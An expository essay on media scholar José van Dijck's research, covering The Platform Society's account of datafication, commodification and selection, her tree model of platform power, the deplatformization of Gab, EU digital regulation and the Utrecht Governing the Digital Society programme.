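# José van Dijck's research on the platform society and public values

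## The Platform Society: the 2018 book and its argument

José van Dijck (born 1960) is a Dutch media scholar who studies how online platforms, most of them owned by a few American companies, come to organise public life, and how societies can protect their values. According to Utrecht University's *Prof. dr. José van Dijck*, she earned a doctorate in comparative literature at the University of California, San Diego, in 1992, became a full professor at the University of Amsterdam in 2001 and was dean of humanities there from 2008 to 2012. Her book *The Culture of Connectivity* (2013) is a critical history of social media. She was president of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences from 2015 to 2018, and in 2017 she took up a chair in media and digital society at Utrecht. She won the Spinoza Prize, the highest academic award in the Netherlands, in 2021.

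In *The Platform Society*, van Dijck, Poell and de Waal (2018) asked what role online platforms play in organising public values in North America and western Europe. They argued that platforms gradually work their way into the institutions through which democratic societies already run, and that the conflict over platforms is about private gain and public benefit. They disagreed with business writers of the time, who described a "platform revolution" in which individuals would trade directly with one another and bypass hotels, taxi firms and universities.

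Their opening case is Airbnb in Amsterdam, where hosts advertised more than 22,000 apartments a year. The rentals brought income to hosts and trade to the city, but also noise, rising house prices and lodgings that escaped the safety rules for hotels. When city managers asked Airbnb for data on its hosts to enforce local rules, the company refused, citing its users' privacy. In December 2016 it agreed to enforce the city's sixty-day limit on rentals itself. Its many competitors had made no such promise, and in October 2017 the council set up a register for online tourist lodgings outside the official hotel trade.

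### Platforms, ecosystems and public values

Van Dijck and colleagues define a platform as a programmable online system designed to organise interactions between users, including companies and public bodies as well as individuals. They examine a platform's data, algorithms and interfaces, ownership, business model, and terms of service. Ownership can matter more than the technology. Couchsurfing, for example, began in 2005 as a volunteer network for travellers who wanted a free bed. When it became a corporation in 2011, many members objected to a business model that relied on advertising and the sharing of their data. Anne Helmond, a platform researcher at Utrecht University, gives a similar definition in the university's *What are platforms?* and adds that a platform sets the conditions under which its users deal with each other.

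A platform ecosystem is a network of platforms that depend on one another and share the same mechanisms. Platformization is the spread of that network into the rest of society. Helmond (2015), in *The Platformization of the Web*, originally coined the term for the way social media platforms extend into other websites and try to make the data there "platform ready". Van Dijck (2017), in *The platform as pizza*, credited Helmond with the term and explained that she, Poell and de Waal had widened it to cover economic, social and political change. In their book, it means the transformation of whole sectors, such as transport or education, as platforms and the organisations that work through them shape each other.

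Public values are those that a society negotiates for the common good. Some, such as privacy, safety and accurate information, protect people as consumers. For society as a whole, van Dijck and colleagues name fairness, equality, solidarity, accountability, transparency and democratic control. They do not give a fixed list because they hold that the content of these values varies with history and ideology. Companies can also create public value, although in most Western democracies the state and public institutions have been given responsibility for protecting it.

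*The Platform Society* divides platforms in the Western ecosystem into infrastructural and sectoral ones. Infrastructural platforms provide services on which others build, such as search engines, app stores, cloud servers, maps, advertising networks and login systems. The Big Five (Alphabet-Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft) own many of the most influential ones. Sectoral platforms serve one field, as Airbnb does for lodging and Coursera for higher education, and they depend on infrastructural platforms. In 2018, Airbnb used Google's maps and relied on Facebook and Google logins to vet hosts and guests, Spotify ran on Google's cloud, and Netflix ran on Amazon's. A company that runs infrastructural platforms can combine data from several sectors, while the law in many European countries treats infrastructure and each sector separately. The labels describe roles, and a company may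 have more than one. Van Dijck later replaced the two-part division with a three-layer model, which she drew as a tree.

In *José van Dijck, Thomas Poell, and Martijn de Waal, The Platform Society*, Miconi (2020) objected to treating the Big Five as one kind of company. He noted that the phrase comes from journalism and that the companies earn their money differently, since data are central for some of them while Apple is basically an industrial company. He is right about revenue. But van Dijck and her co-authors group the five because they provide services that others cannot easily do without, and a maker of mobile games depends on Apple's app store as much as on Google's. The grouping therefore supports their claims about dependence better than any claim that data are the source of all five companies' profits.

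### Datafication, commodification and selection

Three mechanisms, in the account of van Dijck and colleagues, drive the ecosystem and recur in every sector it enters.

Datafication means turning activity into data, including activity that nobody measured before. When a reader clicks a Facebook Like button on an outside website, the click appears in the Facebook feed and adds to the page's public count. Administrators receive it as part of a summary of their audience, and Facebook uses it to calculate which advertisements and friends to suggest. *The Platform Society* argues that such data are never raw, because the button's designers have already decided what a reader can express with it. The data then circulate, mostly through application programming interfaces (APIs), which give other companies' software access to the part of a platform's data that the platform chooses to share.

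Commodification is the turning of objects, activities, emotions and ideas into tradable goods. The currency may be money, attention, data or the number of users. Platforms do this by running multisided markets, which bring together separate groups such as readers, publishers and advertisers, and they often give one group free access to attract the rest. Because each group is drawn by the others, large platforms tend to grow larger, and The Platform Society argues that this creates a strong tendency towards monopoly. The book also argues that commodification can both benefit users and make them dependent on platforms. Someone with a spare room can earn money from it, but becomes dependent on terms that the operator can change.

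Selection is the steering of what users see and do, through interfaces and algorithms that respond to their behaviour. It covers personalised feeds, rankings of trends and reputations, and moderation, which is the removal of content or people. In 2011 Occupy protesters in New York and Boston suspected Twitter of censorship because their hashtags never reached the local lists of trending topics. No one had censored them. Twitter had built the lists to pick up sudden increases in a term's use rather than steady heavy use, so a design choice the protesters knew nothing about determined how visible they were.

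*The Platform Society* mainly argues that these mechanisms change who decides which values count. Editors used to choose the news and teachers the exercises, and others could hold both to professional norms. When ratings and algorithms take over the choice, the operator sets the criteria in private and millions of users supply the signals. Van Dijck and colleagues add that the operators' criteria carry a libertarian outlook, in which individuals look after themselves and owe little to collective arrangements. This account of how authority moves is an interpretation, which the sector cases illustrate but do not measure. The book does not treat the outcome as fixed, since users can leave and institutions can choose how far to adopt a platform.

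### Uber in urban transport

The transport chapter shows most clearly how the three mechanisms work together. Uber's app turns car locations, traffic conditions and demand for rides into data that software can match. It also reads the motion sensor in passengers' phones, from which the company can infer traffic flow and even potholes. City planners could use this information, but in 79% of the cases in which regulators sought Uber's data, the company wanted to share less than they asked for, according to a 2016 study by Tsay, Accuardi and Schaller that van Dijck and colleagues cite.

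Uber uses these data to price each ride. The company sets the fare and, at the time of the book, generally kept 25 to 30% of it. When demand exceeded supply, an algorithm raised the price, which reached as much as eight times the normal rate during one New York snowstorm. In spring 2017, Uber began testing fares based on what it estimated a particular passenger would pay in a particular situation. Uber argues that higher prices bring out drivers when people need them. This may well be true, but outsiders cannot check whether the formula favours passengers, drivers or the company. Uber also leaves some costs to others. New York's regular taxi drivers paid 30 cents a ride into a fund for accessible taxis, but Uber imposed no such levy on its rides. Uber's drivers counted as independent entrepreneurs without the rights of employees, though the company set their prices and sent them prompts to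 keep working when they tried to log off.

Selection happens when the app matches drivers with passengers, and again when they rate each other from one to five stars. A driver whose average fell below about 4.65 could lose access to the app. Some economists and technologists have proposed such ratings as a substitute for regulation. Van Dijck and colleagues answer that passengers can judge a driver's manners but not the car's brakes, and that ratings don't show which districts drivers avoid. Ratings may also do little to distinguish one user from another. Tom Slee analysed almost 200,000 evaluations on the carpooling service BlaBlaCar and found that 98% gave five stars.

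City governments had traditionally used licences and subsidies to protect affordable fares, service in every district and access for disabled passengers. Uber claimed that it was only a connector, outside the transport sector and therefore not bound by its rules. The European Court of Justice rejected that position in December 2017. Van Dijck and colleagues want governments to go beyond allowing or banning platforms and change their mechanisms. Their example is a bill in São Paulo under which ride-hailing companies would buy credits from the city for every mile they carried a passenger. Credits could cost less in districts with poor public transport or for journeys by disabled people. The bill was still under review when they wrote, so it gives no evidence of results. Helsinki ran a public alternative, an on-demand minibus service called Kutsuplus, but stopped it after two years because each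 trip needed a subsidy of 17 euros, even though the number of rides had risen by 59% in 2015.

### News, health and education

News is mostly a private business with a public function, and platforms have changed how editing works. A newspaper bundles hard news with entertainment, whereas a platform distributes each item separately, and items that provoke emotion spread furthest. Digital publishers adapted by publishing large volumes and letting users sort through them. In 2016, BuzzFeed published an average of 6,365 posts a day, compared with about 230 pieces at the *New York Times*. Van Dijck and colleagues conclude that responsibility for accurate and comprehensive news shifts from professional editors to the individual reader. They also report facts that fit less well with a story of decline. BuzzFeed had hired about 250 reporters and editors by 2015, and researchers still disputed whether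 personalised feeds enclose people in "filter bubbles" of agreeable opinion.

*The Platform Society* finds that operators of health platforms promise both a personal service and a contribution to medical research. Royal Free, a British National Health Service hospital, gave Google's DeepMind access to data on 1.6 million patients for an app to monitor people with kidney disease. In July 2017 Britain's National Data Guardian concluded that the agreement had an inappropriate legal basis. Besides the privacy problem, a company might end up owning the analytical knowledge drawn from public records.

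The education chapter deals with AltSchool, a Californian start-up for primary and secondary schooling, and with Coursera. The value at stake is *Bildung*, the ideal that schools form knowledgeable citizens as well as skilled workers. Software that tracks every pupil's progress favours skills it can measure, and it moves part of the assessment from the teacher to the software's designers. Van Dijck and colleagues acknowledge that hardly anyone had yet studied the effects of such teaching. They use this lack of research against the companies' promises, but it also leaves the critics' fears unproven.

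### Who should protect public values

In their last chapter, van Dijck and colleagues recommend that companies, governments and civil society (citizens, cooperatives, non-profit groups and independent public institutions) negotiate values together, in each sector and from the design stage onwards. For news, the book suggests a council in which the news industry, advertisers and citizens would jointly set standards for filtering. Van Dijck applies the same reasoning to fake news and hate speech in Diggit Magazine's video interview *Professor José van Dijck on today's 'platform society'*, where she says that Facebook cannot be solely responsible for them and should not have to solve them alone.

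When responsibility is shared, it can easily happen that nobody takes it. Van Dijck and colleagues concede that shared responsibility is an ideal rather than current practice. Cooperatives lack the capital to grow, public institutions lack money and technical staff, and the large companies have little reason to disclose how their systems work. They therefore give the final duty to governments, particularly European ones, which they urge to negotiate on behalf of citizens instead of merely refereeing a market. A government can do this as a regulator, as a demanding customer that asks, for instance, whether a state school may require pupils to log in through Facebook, and as a builder of its own systems, as Estonia did with a single portal for tax, identification and health information. The main obstacle they see is that the law treats privacy, competition, tax and labour separately, while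 a platform company's power comes from combining data across all of them.

### What the method can show

The book is a conceptual analysis that defines its terms and applies the same three mechanisms to four sectors. It draws its facts from other scholars' research, press reports, court rulings and company documents. Plantin (2018), in *Review essay*, thought the systematic comparison a strength because it shows how one mechanism varies, for instance how much further commodification goes at a genetic testing company than elsewhere. Five years after the book's publication, Finger, in *Digital Governance Book Review*, still ranked its analysis among the best available.

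A comparison of this kind can show that a mechanism is present and how it plausibly leads to a conflict over values, but not how large its effect is. *The Platform Society* notes, for example, that average traffic speed in central Manhattan fell to about 8.1 miles an hour, some 12% below the 2010 level, after ride-hailing services arrived. The figure does not separate Uber's effect from that of roadworks, deliveries or a growing economy. The cases also come from places where a dispute had already broken out, so they do not show how often platforms enter a sector without one. Van Dijck and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can observe platforms' algorithms only indirectly, because companies keep them secret.

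### Are public values too vague to settle a conflict?

Both sides in the Amsterdam dispute appealed to public values. Airbnb invoked privacy when it withheld its hosts' data, and the city invoked safety and fair competition when it requested the data. A list of public values does not determine who should win unless the values are ranked. Van Dijck and colleagues acknowledge that no universal recipe exists for such negotiations, and that fairness in healthcare differs from fairness in education.

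They reply that they left the values open deliberately, because people contest values in democratic debate, and if scholars fixed a ranking in advance, they would take the decision away from voters. Spelling out the values can also narrow a conflict. A city that wants to know whether Uber neglects poor districts needs totals by district, not passengers' names, so accountability and privacy are compatible in that case. The reply is weaker where one group's gain is another's loss, as with Amsterdam homeowners who profit from tourists and tenants who face higher rents. The idea of public values helps identify what is at stake there, but an elected body still has to choose.

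Miconi made a more radical version of this complaint. He argued that *The Platform Society* borrows "commodification" from the Marxist tradition but describes platforms as markets in which the parties look for agreement. For Marx, capital extracts value before anyone meets in the market, because it already owns the means of production. On that view, a negotiation between Uber and its drivers comes too late to matter. Miconi overstates his case when he says that the book pays very little attention to labour, since the transport chapter discusses the drivers' missing protections and weak bargaining position at some length. His theoretical point is harder to answer. The book's best response is that lost trust costs companies money. It cites Facebook's loss of almost 10% of its market value in March 2018, after the news that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the profiles of 50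 million users. The risk of such losses gives a company a reason to avoid scandals, but much less reason to give up a profitable pricing formula that nobody outside can inspect.

### Has "platformization" lost its meaning?

The other objection comes from Helmond, who coined the term "platformization". *The Platformization of Everything* (2026) finds that researchers in many disciplines have used the term productively but have often confused it with "digitization", which has eroded the concept. Miconi warned in 2020 that "platform" might become a universal keyword. The 2018 book lends some support to these criticisms, since on a single page it uses "platformization" first for the continual change in the status of platforms and then for the transformation of entire sectors. The looseness comes from the word "platform" itself, which was an industry term before scholars began to study it (Helmond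 and van der Vlist, 2024). Van Dijck observed in 2017 that online businesses have a lot at stake in keeping the word vague.

A defender of the book can point out that its concepts provide a test for platformisation. A hospital that moves its paper files to its own computers has digitised them, but it has platformised its work only if an outside platform also captures the data, turns them into something of commercial value and begins to steer what doctors or patients do. Many loose uses of the word would fail this test, and the fault would then lie more with later users than with the definition.

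Helmond redefines platformization more narrowly as a platform-specific "transcoding", a process in a particular setting that makes practices and domains "platform-ready". An example from the transport chapter fits this definition well. Google developed a standard file format for public transport timetables, which allowed Google Maps to display the schedules of 18,000 cities. A researcher can check whether a transport authority has adopted the format, when it did so and what it had to change. These questions are much more definite than whether transport has been transformed. The narrower definition doesn't cover who pays for accessible taxis once the timetables are online. For such questions, van Dijck and colleagues' broader definition remains useful, provided that they and their readers name the mechanism they have in mind.

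## How platform power is layered, and what Europe should do about it

In the years after *The Platform Society*, van Dijck worked on the obstacle named in its last chapter, the division of the law into separate fields. *Reframing platform power* (van Dijck, Nieborg and Poell, 2019) begins with the European Commission's fines against Google. In July 2018 the Commission fined Google 4.3 billion euros for requiring manufacturers of Android phones to pre-install a dozen of its apps. It had earlier fined the company for favouring its own shopping service in search results.

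Van Dijck and her co-authors welcomed the Commission's activity but questioned its assumptions. Competition law protects people as consumers, who want choice and fair prices, but as citizens they may also want to know whether a company can use shopping data to target political advertisements. The law is also applied to one company at a time, so critics of the Android fine asked why Apple, which bundles its own phones, operating system and app store, had not been fined. And it treats a search engine as a market, although Google handled about 90% of European searches and many businesses depended on it to be found.

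For such cases van Dijck and colleagues suggested a "firewall" around the search engine, with independent oversight of its algorithms and data, as a milder remedy than breaking up the company. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had defended bundling by arguing that it makes phones easier to use and helps outside developers. His defence covers consumers and app makers, but not the question about political advertising.

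### Roots, trunk and branches

Van Dijck also wanted an image of the whole platform system. In 2017 she compared it to a pizza, with a crust made by the Big Five in the United States and toppings added anywhere in the world, but she admitted at once that this did little to explain the unequal power of crust and toppings. *Seeing the forest for the trees* (2021, online 2020) replaced the pizza with a tree. It appeared in Portuguese as *Ver a Floresta por suas Árvores* in 2022.

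The roots are the digital infrastructure: cables, satellites, chips, data centres and the protocols that address and route data. Private companies, states and non-profit bodies are all involved in it. One of the non-profits, ICANN, manages internet domain names, and van Dijck presents it as a model of shared governance, though she adds that this model is under pressure. Google has put billions into data centres and undersea cables, and the American government has intervened against the Chinese company Huawei's plans for 5G networks in Europe.

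The trunk consists of intermediary platforms, which stand between the infrastructure and the services people use in a particular sector. They include login and payment systems, email and messaging, social networks, search engines, advertising services, online marketplaces and app stores. The Big Five dominate this layer, and states and non-profit organisations are almost absent from it. The branches are the sectors, such as health, education, news, transport and finance, where public institutions, start-ups and older firms still operate platforms alongside the Big Five. Van Dijck finds more variety in both the branches and the roots than in the trunk.

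The 2018 book called search engines, app stores and login systems "infrastructural" platforms. In the tree, most of them move to the trunk, and "infrastructure" mainly means the cables, machines and protocols underneath. The distinction has a legal purpose. If a search engine is infrastructure, legislators will think of rules for water or electricity, whereas a separate middle layer raises the question of whether such services need their own legal status. Cloud computing fits the scheme badly. Van Dijck describes it as part of a gradual transition between roots and trunk, and the drawing that accompanies her article places it at the bottom of the trunk.

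Most theorists had pictured platforms as a stack of layers, as Benjamin Bratton did in *The Stack* (2016). Van Dijck objects that some people who use this image treat each platform as separate from the infrastructure it runs on, and that others assume corporate and state interests come in separate stacks, which she thinks is less and less true. She also says that a stack suggests a random pile, while platforms form a hierarchy. This last objection is unfair to engineers, for whom each layer of a stack depends on the one below. The tree's real advantage is that it shows a narrow middle through which data pass in both directions. Van Dijck still kept the older image, and in *Rewind* (2023), an episode of the podcast Reimagining the Internet, she presented the tree as a way of looking at the stack.

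### How the trunk grows

Van Dijck argues that three dynamics concentrate power in the trunk. The first is vertical integration, in which a company connects its services across layers so that data flow easily among them. When she wrote, Apple integrated downwards by reserving the iPhone's payment chip for Apple Pay, which kept rival payment services from using it. A company integrates upwards when it extends its services into a sector.

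Van Dijck illustrates the upward movement with the primary school. A school buys Chromebooks, laptops that come with Google's search engine, login, Gmail and Google Suite for Education. The suite includes spelling and mathematics tools and personalised learning algorithms, and it can also track pupils' performance and take over some of the school's administration. When a pupil does an exercise, the data travel from the public school, a branch, through Google's services in the trunk into a data stream that the company controls. The school never has to decide to hand a public task to a company. She told Reimagining the Internet that 80% of Dutch primary schools were using Google's system by 2023.

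The example traces a route that data can take. Van Dijck gives no figures for how much data takes it and does not examine what Google's contracts with schools allow, so she demonstrates dependence rather than misuse. Dependence is enough to raise the question she and her colleagues asked in 2019, whether the law should treat schoolchildren as customers or as a vulnerable group that needs special protection.

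The second dynamic is "infrastructuralization", in which an intermediary platform becomes hard for others to do without. Facebook, with more than two billion users, could link data from WhatsApp, Instagram, Messenger and its login and advertising services out of public view. Governments also depend on platforms. In *Governing trust in European platform societies*, van Dijck (2021) discusses Germany's Corona-Warn-App, which traced contacts during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its developers argued over whether data storage should be central or decentralised, and there was another dispute over distributing the app through Apple's App Store. Even a public health authority that designed its own app could need a company's permission to get it onto people's phones.

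In the third dynamic, cross-sectorization, companies expand from one sector into others. In 2018 Amazon introduced software for searching medical files and acquired PillPack, an online pharmacy. Van Dijck suggests that the company could become a single gateway for diagnosis, prescriptions and delivery, and could combine what it learns in each. She argues that the three dynamics together make the American ecosystem like a giant Californian sequoia whose trunk keeps getting thicker and taller. She compares the Chinese ecosystem, built around Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, to a bamboo with a similarly tall trunk, though it is under much closer state control.

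### Why one law at a time is not enough

Van Dijck uses two American studies to test existing legal approaches. Lina Khan, a competition lawyer, showed how Amazon can use its cloud service to spot successful smaller companies and obstruct them. She proposed banning such combinations of services in advance and giving some platforms the duties of a common carrier, which must serve all customers on equal terms. Philip Napoli, a media scholar, examined Facebook, which presents itself as both a public square and a marketplace and so avoids the obligations of either. American law exempts the company from most liability for what users post, even when it selects and filters their posts.

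Van Dijck accepts both analyses. Her complaint is that competition law addresses Amazon's market conduct and media law addresses Facebook's effect on public debate, while both companies grow through the same three dynamics. Privacy law is similarly partial. By 2020 Europe had used all three kinds of law, with fines for Google, the General Data Protection Regulation of 2018 and German rules against hate speech. She judged that none of these measures had changed the system.

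Van Dijck also argues that the Big Five govern the trunk jointly, because they coordinate as well as compete. Apple's iCloud ran on Amazon's and Microsoft's servers, and Facebook needed Apple's and Google's app stores. In December 2018 the *New York Times* revealed that Facebook had for years given Amazon, Spotify and Microsoft's Bing access to users' private profiles. Mark Zuckerberg objected to breaking up the companies, arguing that they would no longer be able to coordinate and work together.

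Van Dijck's evidence shows that the companies depend on one another and sometimes exchange data, but not that they set common rules on purpose. Firms in most industries buy from competitors, and a supply contract is not a joint decision about rules. The economist Diane Coyle describes the same companies as fierce rivals within each segment, and the legal scholar Nicolas Petit thinks their rivalry keeps digital markets healthy. Van Dijck's legal point holds even if the companies don't set rules together, because an authority that examines each company alone can overlook the effects of their agreements with each other.

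Van Dijck looks to Europe for reform partly because of its large market and partly because of its political tradition. In *Governando sociedades digitais* (2022), a translation of a 2020 English essay, she rejects Silicon Valley's complaint that European regulators act out of jealousy. She appeals to the "Rhineland model", in which state, market and civil society share power and the government actively protects the common good. She argues that American platforms leave hardly any room for public space online. Her position is normative, and a reader who trusts markets more can accept her tree model of platform power without supporting her reforms.

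### What van Dijck proposes

The tree article closes by recommending three groups of principles for the whole ecosystem. Legal principles would define each layer and its responsibilities. If the law classed cloud services as infrastructure, it could require them to be neutral and open. If it classed social networks as sectoral services, like news organisations, it could hold them responsible for content. Van Dijck does not decide whether intermediary platforms should have their own status or have to choose between the other two.

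Technical principles would shape how systems are designed. The most concrete are interoperability, which lets services from different providers work together, and data portability, which lets users take their data elsewhere. Both would make it easier to leave a company's closed set of services, and would support legal limits on vertical integration and cross-sectorization.

The civic principles concern the boundary between public and private, including whether a company may connect data from schools and hospitals with data from outside the public sector. Under "data sovereignty", users would decide this for their own data. They could keep it private, donate it anonymously to a common pool or release it to chosen companies. Van Dijck mentions Solid, a project by the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, as an example.

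The resulting European tree would be federated and decentralised, and users could switch providers at every level. Public institutions and civil society would run independent platforms in all three layers. Van Dijck saw first signs of this in Angela Merkel's 2019 call for a European public cloud and in GAIA-X, a German-French plan for shared data infrastructure.

She acknowledges that she is only sketching these principles, and she leaves a conflict among them unresolved. Interoperability weakens a dominant company by letting data move, while privacy often requires that data stay where they are. Data sovereignty would leave individual users to resolve this conflict by choosing a regime for each service. This is a poor solution for the classroom, because a seven-year-old cannot make the choice, and a parent who refuses may leave the child without the software the rest of the class uses.

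### Gab and the power to exclude

Exclusion shows most directly what control over the middle of the system means. *Deplatforming* usually refers to removing a person or group from a platform. *Deplatformization and the governance of the platform ecosystem* (van Dijck, de Winkel and Schäfer, 2021) introduced the term "deplatformization" for exclusion on a larger scale. *Deplatforming and deplatformization as governance strategies*, a later handbook chapter by the same three researchers, describes it as a systemic effort to push an entire platform to the fringes by denying it the infrastructural services it needs to function online.

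Their example is Gab, a social network that presented itself as a freer alternative to Twitter and attracted the far right. In 2018 Microsoft's cloud service Azure ended its contract with Gab, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The hosting company Joyent also rejected it, and the payment companies PayPal and Stripe blocked it. After a Gab user killed eleven people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh that October, GoDaddy, which registered Gab's domain name, told it to find another registrar. Gab still had its software and users, but it had lost hosting, payment and domain services that other companies controlled.

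These events support van Dijck's claim that platforms form a hierarchy, but they fit less well with her claim about who is at the top. Of the five companies, only Microsoft belongs to the Big Five, and domain registration belongs to the roots. A company's power to exclude others seems to come from holding a position they depend on, whether or not it is one of the Big Five. The Big Five do hold many such positions. In January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, Apple removed Parler, another network popular with the American right, from the App Store, and Amazon stopped hosting it.

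Exclusion also has limits. Several of the American far right's core websites lost more than half their traffic after deplatformization, but according to a review published by the Social Science Research Council, the early consensus that it had crippled the movement was correct only on the surface. Gab itself survived. In *A view from the fringes*, de Wilde de Ligny and de Winkel (2026) found that exclusion had reinforced a different way of sustaining the platform, with support from a community that values Gab for its opposition to the mainstream. Companies in the middle of the system can take away a platform's reach and income, but they cannot always close it, and they may strengthen the loyalty of those who stay.

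Few people will regret that a violent community lost its payment service, but private companies made the decision under their own terms and no public body reviewed it. Van Dijck, de Winkel and Schäfer point out that the companies consolidate their power over the ecosystem while keeping it clean of toxic content. Every successful exclusion confirms that they decide who may take part. In the interview *Deplatformization, platform governance and global geopolitics*, van Dijck concludes that public institutions should play a more active part. But a government with influence over hosting and payments could use it against opponents, so she would need to say which institution decides and who can appeal.

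### The European laws that followed

In 2022 the European Union adopted two laws that address much of this criticism. One of them, the Digital Markets Act, imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control services such as search engines, app stores, social networks, messaging, browsers, advertising and cloud computing. These services are close to those van Dijck places in the trunk. A gatekeeper may not combine personal data from such a service with data from its other services unless the user consents, which restrains cross-sectorization. It also may not rank its own products above those of competitors, which restrains vertical integration. Gatekeepers' messaging services must open basic functions to rivals that ask.

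The Digital Services Act deals with content and its effects on society. Its duties increase with a service's role and size, and platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks they create, such as those to elections and fundamental rights. This is close to the move from consumers to citizens that van Dijck and her colleagues had asked for. Speaking to Reimagining the Internet in 2023, she welcomed both laws, and the Digital Services Act in particular, for putting "some fences around what is allowed in Europe". The programme's introduction calls her research foundational to such regulation. The laws resemble her ideas, but legislators may not have taken them from her, and many other scholars had also described the large platforms as gatekeepers.

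The two laws still do not govern the ecosystem as a whole. They assign duties to individual companies and services, so agreements among the Big Five remain largely a matter for ordinary competition law. When the Commission named its first gatekeepers in September 2023, it chose the Big Five and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but included none of their cloud services, on which schools, hospitals and governments rely. Neither law has special rules for a public classroom that runs on one company's products. Both limit what the largest companies may do, but neither creates the independent platforms that van Dijck wants in every layer.

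The later European Media Freedom Act gives journalism a legal privilege against arbitrary moderation by platforms. In *Institutionalising platform dependence*, Papaevangelou and van Drunen (2026) argue that the act may instead entrench platform companies' discretion over journalism, because it entrusts them with critical steps of the procedure. They blame the EU for underestimating the companies' material interests and for relying too much on fair procedures and negotiation among interested parties. In their view, only structural measures will loosen the companies' hold. Their argument is based on the law's design and earlier research, and does not measure the law's effect on newsrooms.

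This finding supports van Dijck's argument that rules for single problems leave the structure intact, since the platforms themselves administer the media privilege. But she had also placed her hopes in organisations where companies, governments and civil society negotiate, and Papaevangelou and van Drunen count that kind of governance among the causes of failure. Companies that control the trunk still have that control when they negotiate. If Papaevangelou and van Drunen are right, van Dijck's proposals for interoperability and independent public platforms matter more than her appeal to shared responsibility, because they would change how much the parties depend on each other.

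### Picture or explanation

Van Dijck concedes that the tree is only a metaphor, and it is misleading in one respect. A sequoia grows thick because of its species, whereas Apple reserved its payment chip for itself and Amazon bought a pharmacy because their managers decided to. Regulators could have stopped either move. Her descriptions of data as oxygen and of a kind of photosynthesis make the metaphor more vivid but don't explain why platforms grow.

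Most of the explanation comes from the three dynamics, which describe how a company turns control of one service into control of others. A researcher could look for each of them in a new case without using the tree image. The image adds the claim that losing a service in the middle of the tree should do more damage than losing one in a branch. Gab's troubles are consistent with this claim, although a single network with unusually loyal users is weak evidence either way.

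Neither the image nor the dynamics set a threshold at which power becomes excessive, and a regulator needs one before it can act against a particular company. *Platform power in the video advertising ecosystem* (2020) credits van Dijck, Nieborg and Poell with two important conceptual steps, including the replacement of consumer welfare with citizen wellbeing, but it still had to develop and test its own method for identifying problematic power. In education, such a method would have to establish how much it costs a school to leave Google, which data the company receives in the meantime, and whether another supplier could take over before the next school year.

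## The Spinoza Prize research: public alternatives and the governance of AI

Van Dijck's proposals raised questions that a media scholar could not answer alone, such as what European law allows or how a public platform can fund itself. At Utrecht University she worked on them with lawyers, computer scientists and scholars of public administration. Their research programme, Governing the Digital Society (GDS), began in September 2019 as one of four new focus areas that shared 1.6 million euros over four years, according to Data School's *Governing the Digital Society is a new focus area at Utrecht University*. Van Dijck led it with the legal scholar Anna Gerbrandy, the public management professor Albert Meijer and Mirko Tobias Schäfer, with whom she wrote about Gab. The programme is now called Shaping Digital Societies.

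The central question of GDS is how to develop and apply principles of good governance for digital societies. Utrecht University's *How to develop and apply principles of (good) governance in digital societies?* describes expected conflicts between values, such as privacy and security or fairness and efficiency, and makes stronger public institutions the main aim. GDS could build on practical work by Data School, a Utrecht group that advises public bodies. Several Dutch municipalities were already using the group's Data Ethics Decision Aid, which helps officials assess a data project.

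Van Dijck received 2.5 million euros for research with the 2021 Spinoza Prize. Utrecht University's *NWO Spinoza Prize awarded to media scholar José van Dijck* reports that the selection committee praised her for opening up the discussion of public values and emphasised her work's effect on society. She regularly advised politicians, for example on the coronavirus apps. Van Dijck planned to spend the money on young researchers in GDS. She also hoped the group would soon help design and test open-source communication tools through its part in PublicSpaces, a coalition of Dutch media and cultural organisations seeking software that respects privacy and transparency.

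The output most clearly linked to the prize is an open-access book, *Governing the Digital Society* (2025), whose editors say the grant made it possible. They also thank the university for time and money, and chose contributors who were already active in GDS. The book therefore reflects the work of the whole programme, and the prize's contribution is hard to separate from the university's.

### Governance by technology and of technology

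*Governing the Digital Society* (van Dijck, van Es and colleagues, 2025) brings together research on platforms, artificial intelligence and public values. Each of its three parts ends with an expert interview, and Meijer assesses the whole book in a final chapter. Helmond, by then co-director of GDS, is one of the editors.

The introduction distinguishes two meanings of governance. Technologies govern people, for instance when the design of a social network determines whether hateful posts spread or disappear, and people govern technologies through laws, government strategies and the policies of a school or city. Like van Dijck in 2018, the editors assign the task of governing technologies to companies and citizens as well as governments.

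In a chapter on Dutch welfare, Gerwin van Schie, Laura Candidatu and Diletta Huyskes examine software that public bodies used to estimate how likely a welfare recipient was to commit fraud. One system drew on 315 indicators. The researchers trace how older assumptions about gender, race and citizenship became indicators, so that the software treated social disadvantage as a sign of possible fraud. The government that uses such technology to govern citizens also has to write the rules for it. This complicates van Dijck's view that governments should have the final duty to protect public values, because here the state itself endangered them.

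In his chapter on the governance of technology, Gabriël van Rosmalen discusses the European Union's plan to help platform workers by making it easier for them to count as employees. He calls this a step in the right direction but is not certain that workers will benefit, because higher labour costs may undermine the companies' business. Deliveroo and the cleaning platform Helpling have left the Netherlands. He proposes that governments also support worker-owned platform cooperatives. According to the 2018 book, cooperatives lack the capital to grow, and Van Rosmalen responds that national and local authorities can help them through the early stages.

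### Mastodon and the degrees of decentralisation

When Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, many users moved to Mastodon, a social network made up of thousands of separately run servers. Some found it awkward to use, and after the American election of 2024 another wave of users left for Bluesky. In their chapter of *Governing the Digital Society*, Mathilde Sanders, a postdoctoral researcher in GDS, and van Dijck argue that a network has at least six features, three technical and three organisational, that its makers can centralise or decentralise separately. Each choice favours some public values at the expense of others. Sanders and van Dijck therefore reject the idea that such networks are the opposite of Facebook or X, as people often describe them.

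| Feature | What decentralising it means | Values it can serve | Values it can weaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Anyone may inspect, copy and change the code | Transparency, cooperation | Ease of use, financial stability |
| Protocol | Independent servers follow common rules and exchange messages | Openness, user control | Safety |
| Data servers | Many operators store the data | Privacy, security against a single failure | Ease of use |
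| Content moderation | Communities make their own rules | Free speech, autonomy | Protection from harmful content |
| Ownership | Users, workers or volunteers own the network | Democratic control, public benefit | Efficiency, access to capital |
| Business model | Donations or subscriptions replace targeted advertising | Privacy, autonomy | Money for security and improvements |

Mastodon's software is open source, and volunteers help to write it. Large companies such as Google and Facebook also publish code when it attracts developers to their systems, so open source alone does not set Mastodon apart from them. GebiedOnline, a small community network that connects Dutch neighbourhoods, instead runs on proprietary software from a social enterprise because that arrangement keeps it solvent.

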